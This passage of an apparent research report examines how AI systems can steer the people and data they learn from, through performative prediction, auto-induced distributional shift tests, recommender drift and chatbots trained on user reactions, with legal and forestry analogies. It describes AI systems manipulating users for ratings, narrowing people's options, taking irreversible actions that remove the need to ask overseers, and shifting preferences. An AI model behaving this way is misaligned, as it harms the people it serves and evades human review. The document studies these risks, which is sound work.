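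A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which takes into account the model's effect on the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a model is much harder to find than a stable one. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, they must know how the world would respond to every other model. The paper also notes that the problem resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. Here the actions are the models that a developer could deploy.

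Users can still drift as a side effect of ordinary retraining. Fybish and Susnjak describe loops in which a model's decisions shrink one group's share of the next round of training data, until in extreme cases the group disappears from it. Training does not reward the model for the group's departure in these loops.

Krueger and colleagues introduced terms to separate side effects from behavior that training rewards. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive some users away whenever others are easier to predict. An algorithm that never connects its recommendations with who later uses the system leaves that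 incentive hidden. A different algorithm might reveal it, but the system might still not pursue it because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

This makes a well-behaved system hard to interpret, because it may have no incentive to change its inputs, or it may have one that its training happens to hide. In the second case, a developer who changes the training method for unrelated reasons could get very different behavior without altering the score.

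### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two environments to find out which algorithms reveal the incentive. They made the environments so simple that a system would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed, and called them unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is 0, but if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will not vary in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the first number by about 0.25 and then eliminates the error on the second. Over many rounds, this lowers the total error whenever the second number's variance is above 0.25. A system fails the test if it deliberately makes bad predictions now to make later ones easier.

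The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, with the agent playing each round against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but cooperating earns 1 more in the next. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, while an agent that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to count only the current reward, so the agents should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because the agent is giving up current reward to improve its own future circumstances, which its designers meant to rule out.

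Systems given ordinary training almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the systems often failed. A learner that had made its own future easier looked like a better learner in these comparisons, so the method copied it. Failures were more common when comparisons were more frequent and when the population was larger, because a larger population was more likely to include at least one learner that happened to make its own future easier.

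The outer selection process has a longer time horizon than the learners, but this cannot be the only explanation, because population-based training failed even when it compared learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues proposed a second mechanism. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards even though it lowers the current reward.

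They tested each explanation separately. First they replaced population-based training with another outer process, which adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over an interval. These agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round, so a longer horizon is enough by itself to produce cooperation. Then they tried Q-learning with no outer process. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In three of the five runs they show, the two estimates stayed close and the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

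The five runs show that telling an agent to ignore the future does not guarantee that it will, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### The simulated news recommender

The same team also simulated a news site. At each step, a user of some type arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article always increases that user type's interest in its topic. Users also become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender was a one-layer neural network, very small even by 2020 standards, and training rewarded it for predicting clicks.

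Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. The recommender became accurate sooner with population-based training. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

A faster learner might cause more drift because it is more accurate, so they also compared the two methods at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift than plain training below 60% accuracy, and with more drift only above that level. They interpreted this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The 60% figure is specific to this simulation and can't be used to predict where a threshold might lie for another system. If the pattern holds more widely, though,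 a test on a weak model could miss behavior that appears in a stronger one.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, in which several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes one copy easier soon moves on, and the next learner gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of plain training. The main exceptions were small populations with frequent comparisons, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in the news simulation, and the researchers concluded that such settings need other remedies.

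The simulation had drift built in, so it cannot show that real readers drift, or by how much. The results also depended on some of its settings, such as users leaving faster than their interests changed. But the users, the recommender and the score were the same in both sets of trials, so the simulation can isolate the effect of the training method, and population-based training increased the existing drift.

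### Accurate forecasts of a world the forecaster shaped

A developer might check whether a system's forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always achieve calibration efficiently, however its predictions affect the outcomes. An observer who compared the forecasts with events might therefore conclude that the system was just very good at forecasting, even if it was influencing the events.

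Perdomo also showed that a forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated and still predict poorly. In his example, an event has a yes-or-no outcome, and its probability depends on the published forecast *p*. If *p* is at most 0.5, the true probability is *p* + 0.01, and if *p* is higher, it is *p* − 0.01. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But the forecast is always close to 0.5, so it explains none of the variation in outcomes, and its squared error is about 0.25. A forecaster who announces 0 makes the event happen only 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01, and one who announces 1 makes it happen 99% of the time, for the same error. These two have the lowest error of any fixed forecast because they make the outcome nearly certain.

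Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should use its influence. That is reasonable when the people in charge have decided which outcome they want, but accuracy alone doesn't determine which outcome to aim for. If the event is a pupil's graduation, a forecast of 0 that leads to almost certain failure has exactly the same error as a forecast of 1 that leads to almost certain success.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises a similar problem for AI systems that only answer questions, which some researchers propose as a safer alternative to systems that act. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the system announces a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, the investors' response makes that probability correct. Both answers have an expected squared error of 0.09, so a rule that rewards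 only accuracy does not favor either, and whatever breaks the tie determines the startup's chances. An answer of 0.8 would also be self-fulfilling, though unstable, but its expected error is 0.16, so a system trained to minimize error would tend to avoid it. Heitzig suggests that a system with this kind of discretion could develop hidden goals, including "a taste for worlds that are easier to predict".

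When predictions change people's behavior, they can also mislead developers about how much a model has learned. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that developers train on one group and then use on a whole population. In the worst case, the first group's behavior changes to match the predictions, so the model looks better than it is, and the population then does the opposite of what the model predicts. The paper illustrates its results with German labor-market records from 1975 to 2017 and forecasts that decide which job seekers get job training. The more people get job training because of the forecasts, the weaker the guarantee that the model's accuracy will carry over to everyone else. It is therefore harder for a system to learn what people are like when it changes them a lot.

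Outside a simulation, people's behavior also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine both kinds of change in one framework and study when retraining can keep up with them. The outside changes make the steering term harder to measure, because a fall in error may come from them, from learning or from the model's influence.

### What deployed systems have shown

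Studies of real recommenders suggest that better prediction does not always narrow users' behavior. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received each improvement as the company released it. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits toward a larger number of moderately popular titles.

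Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, attribute this to better inference. An older algorithm recommends hits when it has too little data about a viewer's taste to recommend anything else, and a newer one needs less data. This is an effect of the learning term. However, they measure the spread of viewing across titles, which could widen even as each viewer became more predictable, for instance if one person watched only Danish thrillers and another only baking contests.

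In simulations using data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that individual users consumed a steadily narrower range of items over 24 rounds of recommendation and retraining. Users in the Amazon data also became much more alike, but the similarity among Last.fm users barely changed even as their individual ranges narrowed.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) used a field experiment on a short-video platform to trace how changing what viewers saw led to changes in the algorithm. They studied a campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use among the viewers in the campaign rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost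 ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to find out that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the algorithm then adjusted its recommendations. On this reading, the system learned about a taste that users already had. The evidence includes which users responded most and how their feeds changed afterwards. The platform's staff made the initial push, so the experiment does not show an algorithm seeking out easier inputs, but it does show how a recommender can keep misjudging people while its routine data look fine, because users cannot respond to what they never see.

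For language models, the closest evidence comes from training on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which users give to roughly one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for these reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also had a bubblier tone and scored somewhat lower on separate measures of helpfulness and safety.

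Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly. When Han and colleagues trained the model too heavily to earn hearts, it began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These lines made an exchange resemble the kind that earns hearts, whether or not the user was finished. This behavior is similar to auto-induced distributional shift but not a clear case of it, because the training scored individual replies to stored conversations and so could not reward the model for changing what users would ask later.

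*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It traces the resulting manipulation to flaws in the feedback and predicts that other training methods would also produce it. Krueger and colleagues found that the training method determined the outcome, but the two can both be right because the rewards arrive at different times. Manipulating a user can earn a thumbs-up in the same conversation, so even short-sighted training will reinforce it. The shifts in the unit tests are rewarded only in later rounds, which short-sighted training usually misses.

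### Predictable people and open questions

A system that makes its inputs more predictable does not necessarily reduce the number of value questions. In the home-care example, the man with a failing memory may ask for his gas stove every time. The planner can predict this request with complete confidence but still needs a ruling on it. Another client may choose between tea and coffee on a whim. Her choice is unpredictable but needs no ruling, because the objective tells the planner to respect her wishes. A planner could forecast all 10,000 clients perfectly and still have 600 cases to send to the panel. If it drove away the clients who were hard to predict, the share of cases that needed a ruling might even rise, because people with unusual wishes often hold them firmly, which makes them easy to predict.

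Training can reward a system for making its own inputs easier when the system's score depends on the panel's rulings. Suppose developers train the planner to predict whether the panel would approve each plan. In covered situations, the answer is nearly certain and the error is close to zero. In ambiguous ones, if the panel is equally likely to approve or reject the plan, the lowest possible expected squared error is 0.25. If 600 of 10,000 cases are ambiguous in this way, they add 0.015 to the average error, while 40 would add only 0.001. A method such as population-based training, if it compared several planners by their error at the end of the year, would tend to copy the one whose clients had stopped raising hard questions.

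None of these experiments tested that case. Krueger and colleagues' recommender predicted clicks rather than rulings. Judging by the arithmetic, though, the pressure would probably be strongest where people have not yet settled what they value. The planner can lower its error by learning from past rulings if the panel's decisions follow a pattern. When the panel has no settled view, past rulings offer little to learn from, so the planner's error can fall only when people make up their minds or the cases stop arriving.

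## Narrowing options and standardizing environments

A system can narrow people's options or standardize their surroundings to keep hard cases from arising, without changing anyone's mind. There is no well-documented example of an AI system doing either to avoid a ruling. But litigants, foresters and engineers have done something similar, and their experience shows what such changes achieve and who bears the loss.

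### Deleting an option, pricing it out or letting it lapse

In the online exchange with Armstrong and Byrnes, Shah described an AI that is unsure whether a person would prefer to explore space or stay on Earth. The AI guesses that the person wants to stay and takes irreversible actions that force them to stay. Shah offered this as an example of a failure caused by not knowing what people value, and he thought an AI could usually avoid such failures by asking.

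The guess alone would do limited damage, because the person could object later and the AI could correct its mistake. The irreversible actions also remove the reason to ask, as removing the gas supply did for the care planner.

Such an AI could remove the option of space travel in several ways. It could dismantle every rocket and destroy the plans. It could leave the rockets alone but make launches so expensive, or permits so slow, that almost nobody applies. Or it could commit the fuel, metals and engineers to projects on Earth. Nobody would have forbidden space travel, but after forty years the engineers would have retired without training successors, and people could no longer choose it.

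The home-care planner could do the same with gas stoves by disconnecting the supply, charging clients heavily to keep it, or spending the maintenance budget elsewhere until the pipes fail an inspection.

A charge doesn't have to be prohibitive to end the consultation. In the earlier example, keeping the stove was worth 10 if the panel would approve and −10 if it would not, approval was 60% likely, and a ruling cost 2. Suppose every gas stove now carries a charge *s* for inspections and insurance. A planner that asks can expect 0.6 × (10 − *s*), and a planner that does not ask gets 2 − *s* or 0, whichever is larger. The value of a ruling is therefore

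*V*(*s*) = 0.6 × (10 − *s*) − max(2 − *s*, 0)

Without a charge, the ruling is worth 4, as before. A charge of 2 raises this to 4.8, because keeping the stove without asking is no longer attractive. Above that the value falls, and at a charge of about 6.7 the ruling is worth only 2, which is what it costs. With any higher charge, even a planner that gives full weight to the man's interests will replace the stove without consulting anyone. Yet at 6.7, keeping the stove would still be worth about 3.3 to a man whose request the panel would have approved. The charge has this effect even if someone set it for good reasons, such as the price of fire insurance.

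Letting an option lapse bypasses a common safeguard. Byrnes wanted an AI in doubt to do nothing and leave the decision to its supervisor, which works only if the option still exists when the supervisor decides. If the gas company disconnects every building whose contract isn't renewed by Friday, a planner that does nothing has eliminated the option by Saturday. Lapses are also the hardest of these changes to trace. A disconnection can be traced by its date and a charge by its price, but a lapse may result from a hundred spending decisions that each looked sensible. Some proposed measures of side effects and lost options would penalize the system for a lapse.

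### Settling a case before a court can rule

The closest human precedent is the litigant who ends a lawsuit to keep a court from ruling on the question it raises. Legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes people who go to court once, such as a divorcing spouse or an injured driver, from "repeat players" such as insurance companies and prosecutors. A case can produce both an immediate result, such as a payment, and a rule that affects later cases. Someone who will never be in court again cares mostly about the payment, while a repeat player may give up money in one case to get a better rule or avoid a worse one.

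Suppose an injured driver claims $20,000 from an insurer. If a court accepted her argument, the new rule would add $500 to each of 2,000 similar claims. The insurer thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, so fighting her would cost it an expected 0.6 × ($20,000 + 2,000 × $500) = $612,000, before legal fees. It is much better off paying her in full. She is better off too, since she gets the full amount without the risk of losing. The other 2,000 claimants get nothing from the deal, and the legal question stays open.

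Galanter expected repeat players to settle cases where they feared a bad rule and fight those where they hoped for a good one, which would skew precedent in their favor. He cites figures showing that the US government appealed to the Supreme Court in about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. These figures are consistent with his argument but do not prove it, because a lower-court defeat usually matters less to the government than to other parties, so it has less reason to appeal.

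He also calls the essay speculative and qualifies this part of it. Most lawsuits do not involve a disagreement about the rule, and he does not think rules are the main influence on settlement. Employees sometimes take a case to trial to protect their own careers. A settlement can also work somewhat like a precedent when lawyers share information about settlements, as he had heard they did in car injury cases. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) adds that repeat players may refuse settlements that a one-time litigant would accept.

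The care planner is a repeat player, and each of its clients is usually a newcomer. Suppose the woman who refuses night visits is about to take her case to the panel, and the planner expects a ruling that would entitle every client to refuse them. If its contracts with night carers would make that ruling expensive, the planner could grant her request the day before the panel meets. This kind of steering leaves the person in the avoided case better off, but clients who never hear about her lose out. The planner's motive here is to avoid a probable answer, whereas in the earlier cost calculation it was to save the effort of asking.

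### What a defendant has to prove

Defendants can also end a lawsuit without the other side's agreement. US federal courts may decide only live disputes, so they must dismiss a case as *moot* if events have given the plaintiff everything a court could order. A defendant could exploit this by stopping the disputed conduct, getting the case dismissed and then resuming the conduct.

The *voluntary cessation* doctrine is meant to prevent that. A defendant who has stopped must prove that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. The Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024) illustrates how much proof this takes. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents had told him he was on the No Fly List, questioned him about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He refused and later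 sued. In 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation and argued that the case was over.

An official declared that the government would not put Fikre back on the list "based on the currently available information". The justices found this insufficient because it covered only what he had already done, and he might later attend a particular mosque or refuse another request to inform on its members. The government also pointed out that it had not relisted him for years, during which he had presumably mixed freely with other Muslims. The Court replied that it could not rely on a guess about his behavior, since he might have avoided them for fear of being listed again.

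If an AI system reports a year with few or no value questions, this may be because people no longer do the things that raised them.

The doctrine does not require a defendant to admit wrongdoing or to accept an answer to the legal question. It also doesn't always prevent a case from becoming moot, as in the Supreme Court's *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020). New York City let people licensed to keep a handgun at home take it to only seven shooting ranges, all within the city. Three gun owners and an association sued in 2013, and two courts upheld the rule.

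In January 2019 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The city then changed the rule to let owners take their guns to second homes and to ranges outside the city, as the plaintiffs had requested. The state also passed a law that made the old rule illegal. In April 2020 the Court held, in a short unsigned opinion that did not discuss voluntary cessation, that the claim against the old rule was moot. Justice Samuel Alito, one of three dissenters, objected that the Court was letting parties manipulate its docket. He also argued that the plaintiffs had not received everything they wanted, since it was unclear whether they could stop for coffee on the way to a range, and that they might still be owed damages.

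City and state officials chose this change publicly, and the plaintiffs benefited from it. Gun owners elsewhere lost, as did anyone who needed to know how courts should judge such rules, including cities trying to write them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the case was moot but urged the Court to address the issue soon. It did so in 2022, when the same association challenged the state's rules on carrying guns. One defendant could not stop others from raising the question, but a single planner that looked after every elderly person in a city could come much closer to doing so.

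Sometimes a defendant tries to end a lawsuit by making an exception for only the person who sued. *The Point Isn't Moot* (2019), an essay that argues for holding governments to the strict standard, describes how Florida's prisons refused kosher food to Orthodox Jewish prisoners. For almost ten years the prison system won cases against prisoners who had no lawyer. When a prisoner with a capable lawyer sued, it began serving kosher meals in his unit only and argued that the case was moot. The appeals court disagreed and ruled against the state. A Massachusetts prison did end one plaintiff's case by giving him kosher meals. These examples were chosen to support an argument, so they don't show how common the practice is. *Bringing Cases Back to Life* (2025) similarly argues that appeals courts have for years held governments to a lighter burden of proof than the Supreme Court requires.

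*The Strategic Mootness Gap* (Lupo, 2026) describes a situation that the voluntary cessation doctrine does not cover. Several married couples have waited almost two years for a decision on a family visa. They suspect the local immigration office of discrimination, so they sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A few weeks later, the government approves their visas and asks the court to dismiss the case. The doctrine doesn't help because these couples will probably never need such a visa again. A separate exception protects group lawsuits, but only after a judge has formally approved the group. Lupo proposes a new exception for defendants who try to end the case before that approval by giving the first plaintiffs what they sued for. She accepts that many plaintiffs would reasonably take the offer and leave the case.

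The visa case suggests why the courts' test would be a poor defense against steering. The voluntary cessation doctrine is meant to catch a defendant who may resume the old conduct, but a planner that had removed a building's gas pipes could prove beyond doubt that the dispute over gas stoves would never recur. In court, a permanent change usually gives the plaintiff what they sued for, but here it is what harms the man with the stove.

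### A forest made to match its tables

Standardizing reduces the number of situations people can be in. Suppose clients' homes differ in twelve yes-or-no features that matter for their care, such as whether there is gas, a staircase, a dog or a lodger. These allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, too many for any panel to consider. If the planner makes eight of the features the same everywhere, only 2⁴ = 16 combinations remain. The panel could rule on all of them in a few afternoons, and the planner would never again encounter a kind of home nobody had considered. This is a small version of the world Hart imagined, in which rules could cover every case.

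Uniformity can also reverse splintering. In the factory that sorts bleggs and rubes, "count the red things" and "count the cubes" began to give different totals when red eggs arrived. If the factory buys only from suppliers whose red objects are all cubes, the totals match again, although nobody has found out which instruction the owners meant.

In *Seeing Like a State* (2020, first published in 1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, worried about a shortage of wood, wanted to know how much timber the state's forests could yield. One early forester sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of colored nails, one color for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail, then counted the nails left over to find how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the volume of wood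 in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, and foresters drew up tables for estimating the yield of a whole forest.

Up to this point the foresters were learning, though only about timber. Their tables left out the leaves that villagers fed to their animals, the bark they used for medicine and the branches they burned. The foresters then changed the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted straight rows of trees of the same age, often of a single species. Norway spruce became the favorite.

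Scott notes that uniform forests reduced the need for discretion. Crews with little training could manage them by following a few written rules. In a mixed forest, someone has to decide whether an oak is worth more as timber or as a source of acorns for the village pigs. A spruce plantation has no oaks, so its foresters never have to choose between the two uses.

State officials chose the change to increase revenue, and for a long time it worked. The new forests produced more usable wood and reversed the decline in supply, and foresters in other countries copied them. But peasants lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines. The damage to the forests became obvious only after foresters had planted the second generation of conifers, and a generation could take eighty years to mature. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure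 spruce. The first generation apparently grew so well because it used up fertility that the old forest had built up in the soil. With the underbrush and dead wood gone, the soil became thinner, and the rows of identical trees were vulnerable to storms and pests.

Uniformity even made some kinds of learning easier. Foresters could test a fertilizer on trees of the same age and species. But they could learn only about plantations this way, and they had removed most of the old forests they could have used for comparison.

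The foresters differ from a steering AI in several ways. They wanted revenue, and the drop in difficult decisions was a side effect. They also never had full control, because villagers kept grazing animals and taking firewood. The biggest difference may be that spruce plantations eventually failed by the foresters' own measure, timber yield, which revealed the mistake. If the care planner gives everyone the same evening routine, its figures on safety and cost may never get worse, even if some clients would have lived differently.

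### Fitting the surroundings to the machine

In robotics, an *envelope* is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) used the word more broadly for fitting surroundings to a machine's limited abilities. For example, manufacturers build dishwashers as waterproof boxes with racks for people to load, rather than as robots that can stand at a sink and handle a wine glass. Factories have long arranged their floors around robots, and Floridi argued that the same was happening in the rest of the world. He thought driverless vehicles were performing better mainly because their surroundings had become easier for them.

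He warned that people might have to adjust to the technology because nothing else would work. The adjustment can be trivial, as when a family stops buying plates that do not fit the dishwasher rack. No single person decides it, since manufacturers, employers and households each make small choices that suit the machine. The important difference from steering is that people buy the dishwasher and arrange the kitchen, while the machine does nothing to bring this about. AI systems have become far more capable since 2011, so they need less help from their surroundings, but they can also do more of the rearranging themselves. For example, a planner that hired contractors to change 10,000 kitchens would be enveloping its own environment.

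Floridi (2013) gave online commerce and financial markets as examples of highly enveloped environments, where machine-readable data are sometimes the only relevant data available. Businesses have since begun to adapt online shopping to AI agents. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a protocol that lets agents buy from online shops through standard messages. Shops that adopt it gain customers, and shoppers save time. But the standard messages may not fit a request such as asking a jeweler to melt down a customer's grandmother's ring and make something for a nephew. If the customer's agent only compares items it can order automatically, the jeweler never gets to decide whether to take on the job. The size of this possible drawback is unknown.

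Digital platforms can standardize people's work as well as their purchases. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give the example of a video site that rewards creators for making consistent videos, because the popularity of such videos is easier to predict. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause:

*P* = max*_f_* (1/*n*) Σ*ᵤ* E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

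Here *n* is the number of participants, *z*(*u*) is how participant *u* behaves now, *z_f*(*u*) is how the same person would behave if the firm took action *f*, and dist measures the difference. For example, if the care planner could move clients' bedtimes by an average of 5 minutes with reminders or 60 minutes with a fixed timetable, and had no stronger method, its performative power over bedtimes would be 60 minutes. Performative power measures how much a firm could change behavior, whether or not it does so.

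Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering instead of learning from the data it has. In their simple market model, customers of a monopoly will put up with changes until the burden equals what the whole service is worth to them. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero, because customers leave as soon as one firm demands more than the other. Competition could therefore protect people from standardization. It would give less protection to a bedridden client who has had the same carers for years, because changing provider is difficult for her.

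### Streets for driverless cars

Engineers call the conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate safely its *operational design domain*. These may include particular streets, speeds, weather and hours of the day. A company can keep a vehicle within these conditions by restricting its use, for example by keeping it off the road in snow. A city can also make more streets meet the conditions by painting clearer lane markings, putting fences along the sidewalk or fining people who cross in the wrong place.

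The two approaches burden different people. Suppose a car can't tell how firmly it should edge through a crowd of teenagers outside a school. This is partly a question of values, because the answer depends on how much the passengers' time matters compared with the teenagers' freedom to wander across the road. The company could have its cars avoid that street at 3 p.m., which would give passengers a longer route, or the city could put up a fence, which would make the teenagers walk to the crossing without anyone having to decide how the car should treat them.

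American cities made a similar change for human drivers in the 1920s. Encouraged by motoring groups, they restricted where people could cross the street and popularized the word "jaywalking" for crossing elsewhere. Pedestrians lost much of their claim to the roadway. The analogy with an optimizer is limited because these rules were public ordinances, which residents could read, oppose and ask their representatives to repeal.

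A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how driverless taxis can struggle when standard conditions suddenly disappear. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. The company's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that a move is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, leaving some taxis waiting long enough to add to the congestion. City officials were urging people to stay off the roads, and Waymo eventually paused its service and had the cars pull over.

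Most of these questions were about safety and facts, so they were not rulings in this report's sense. But the episode shows a weakness in the earlier cost formula, which assumed that every ruling costs the same. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests an hour and normally gets 20. If a blackout raises the number to 300 for three hours, 600 requests will still be waiting afterward, and the last of them will wait another six hours. A system that faces such surges has an extra reason to prevent unusual situations, because they tend to arrive together.

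Waymo responded with plans to change its cars and did not ask the city to change its streets. It said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. The cars could request fewer checks because they had better information, which is a form of learning, or because Waymo had lowered the threshold for going ahead without confirmation, which is a judgment about acceptable risk. An outsider who saw only the drop in requests could not tell how much was due to each. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to demand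 proof that the company could cope with an earthquake.

### What standardization is good for

Much standardization is worth having even though it removes choices. Some useful systems rely on algorithms that nobody can fully explain. *AI and the path to envelopment* argues that, for safety, these systems should be confined to "envelopes", small physical or virtual environments where they can do their job without harming anyone, as factory robots are confined by fences. The paper adds that people must already know some basic things about a system before they can build a suitable envelope for it. The care planner would be hard to confine this way because it operates in people's homes.

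Uniform rules can also be fairer than discretion. Galanter cites a study of a small claims court where the clerk scheduled cases to suit the companies that sued debtors most often. He got to know their representatives and tended to believe them over debtors he had never met. A standard timetable and form would have helped the debtors. Similarly, a planner that decides every request individually may give more to clients who are articulate, or whose daughters phone every week.

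Standardization is usually cheaper as well, and the savings can be spent on clients. If identical stoves and fixed visiting hours let the planner serve 11,000 clients on a budget that used to cover 10,000, then 1,000 people get care who would otherwise have had none. Someone has to weigh that benefit against what the first 10,000 gave up, and also consider whether they consented to it.

The argument from fairness is limited because treating everyone alike is fair only if their differences don't matter. Florida's prisons could have said that they offered every prisoner the same food, but an Orthodox Jewish prisoner had to choose between breaking religious law and going hungry. Whether a prison kitchen should accommodate religious differences is a value question, and serving everyone the same meal settles it in practice before anyone has ruled on it.

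## Homogenizing human opinion

Removing gas stoves or fixing everyone's bedtime leaves people's wishes unchanged, but a system can also change the wishes themselves. An objective covers more situations if more people accept its answers, whatever their reasons. If half of the care planner's clients object to night visits, the planner needs a ruling from the panel on when it may send carers anyway, but if almost all of them come to like the visits, it can send carers to everyone without consulting the panel. The panel's caseload shrinks by the same amount whether the clients learned about the danger of falls or heard the same friendly remark every evening for a year.

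Homogenizing opinion works most directly on questions that are open because people disagree. When nobody has a view yet, as when patients were first put on ventilators, there is no disagreement to remove. But a system that talks to people before they have thought about a question can give them the same view, and disagreement may then never appear.

### Three routes to agreement

Suppose five clients rate night visits on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (very welcome). The planner could make their answers look more agreeable in several ways.

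| What happens | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone moves up by 15 | 35, 55, 65, 75, 95 | 65 | 20 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 35, 45, 50, 55, 65 | 50 | 10 |
| Nobody asks the two most extreme clients | 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 8 |

Raising every client's rating by the same amount changes what the clients want but leaves them as far apart as before. It can still settle a yes-or-no question, because if the planner treats any rating below 50 as a refusal, refusals fall from two to one. Moving every rating toward the average makes the clients more alike without changing the average itself. Leaving out the extreme ratings produces the narrowest spread of the three, without changing anyone's mind.

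Most studies of AI and opinion measure only one of these effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Many measure the text that AI models produce, or that people write with a model's help, rather than anyone's opinions.

### When the AI can change what a person wants

Most methods for aligning AI describe a person's wishes with a single, fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step.

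They then added *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both the world and the person, so the model specifies the probability of reaching a new state *s*′ and a new *θ*′ together, given *s*, *θ* and the action. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R*_*θ*, so the same action can have a different value to the same person before and after the AI has influenced them.

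The main example is Bob, who at first wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can either show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he becomes a believer or remains one. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it.

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

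Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30. If Bob judges each step as he feels at the time, converting him by showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him. Over *n* steps the totals are 10*n* for doing nothing and 100*n* − 200 for conversion, so conversion scores higher when *n* is at least 3. If the original Bob judges all three steps, conversion scores −300 and the AI leaves him alone. If the final Bob judges them, conversion scores 300.

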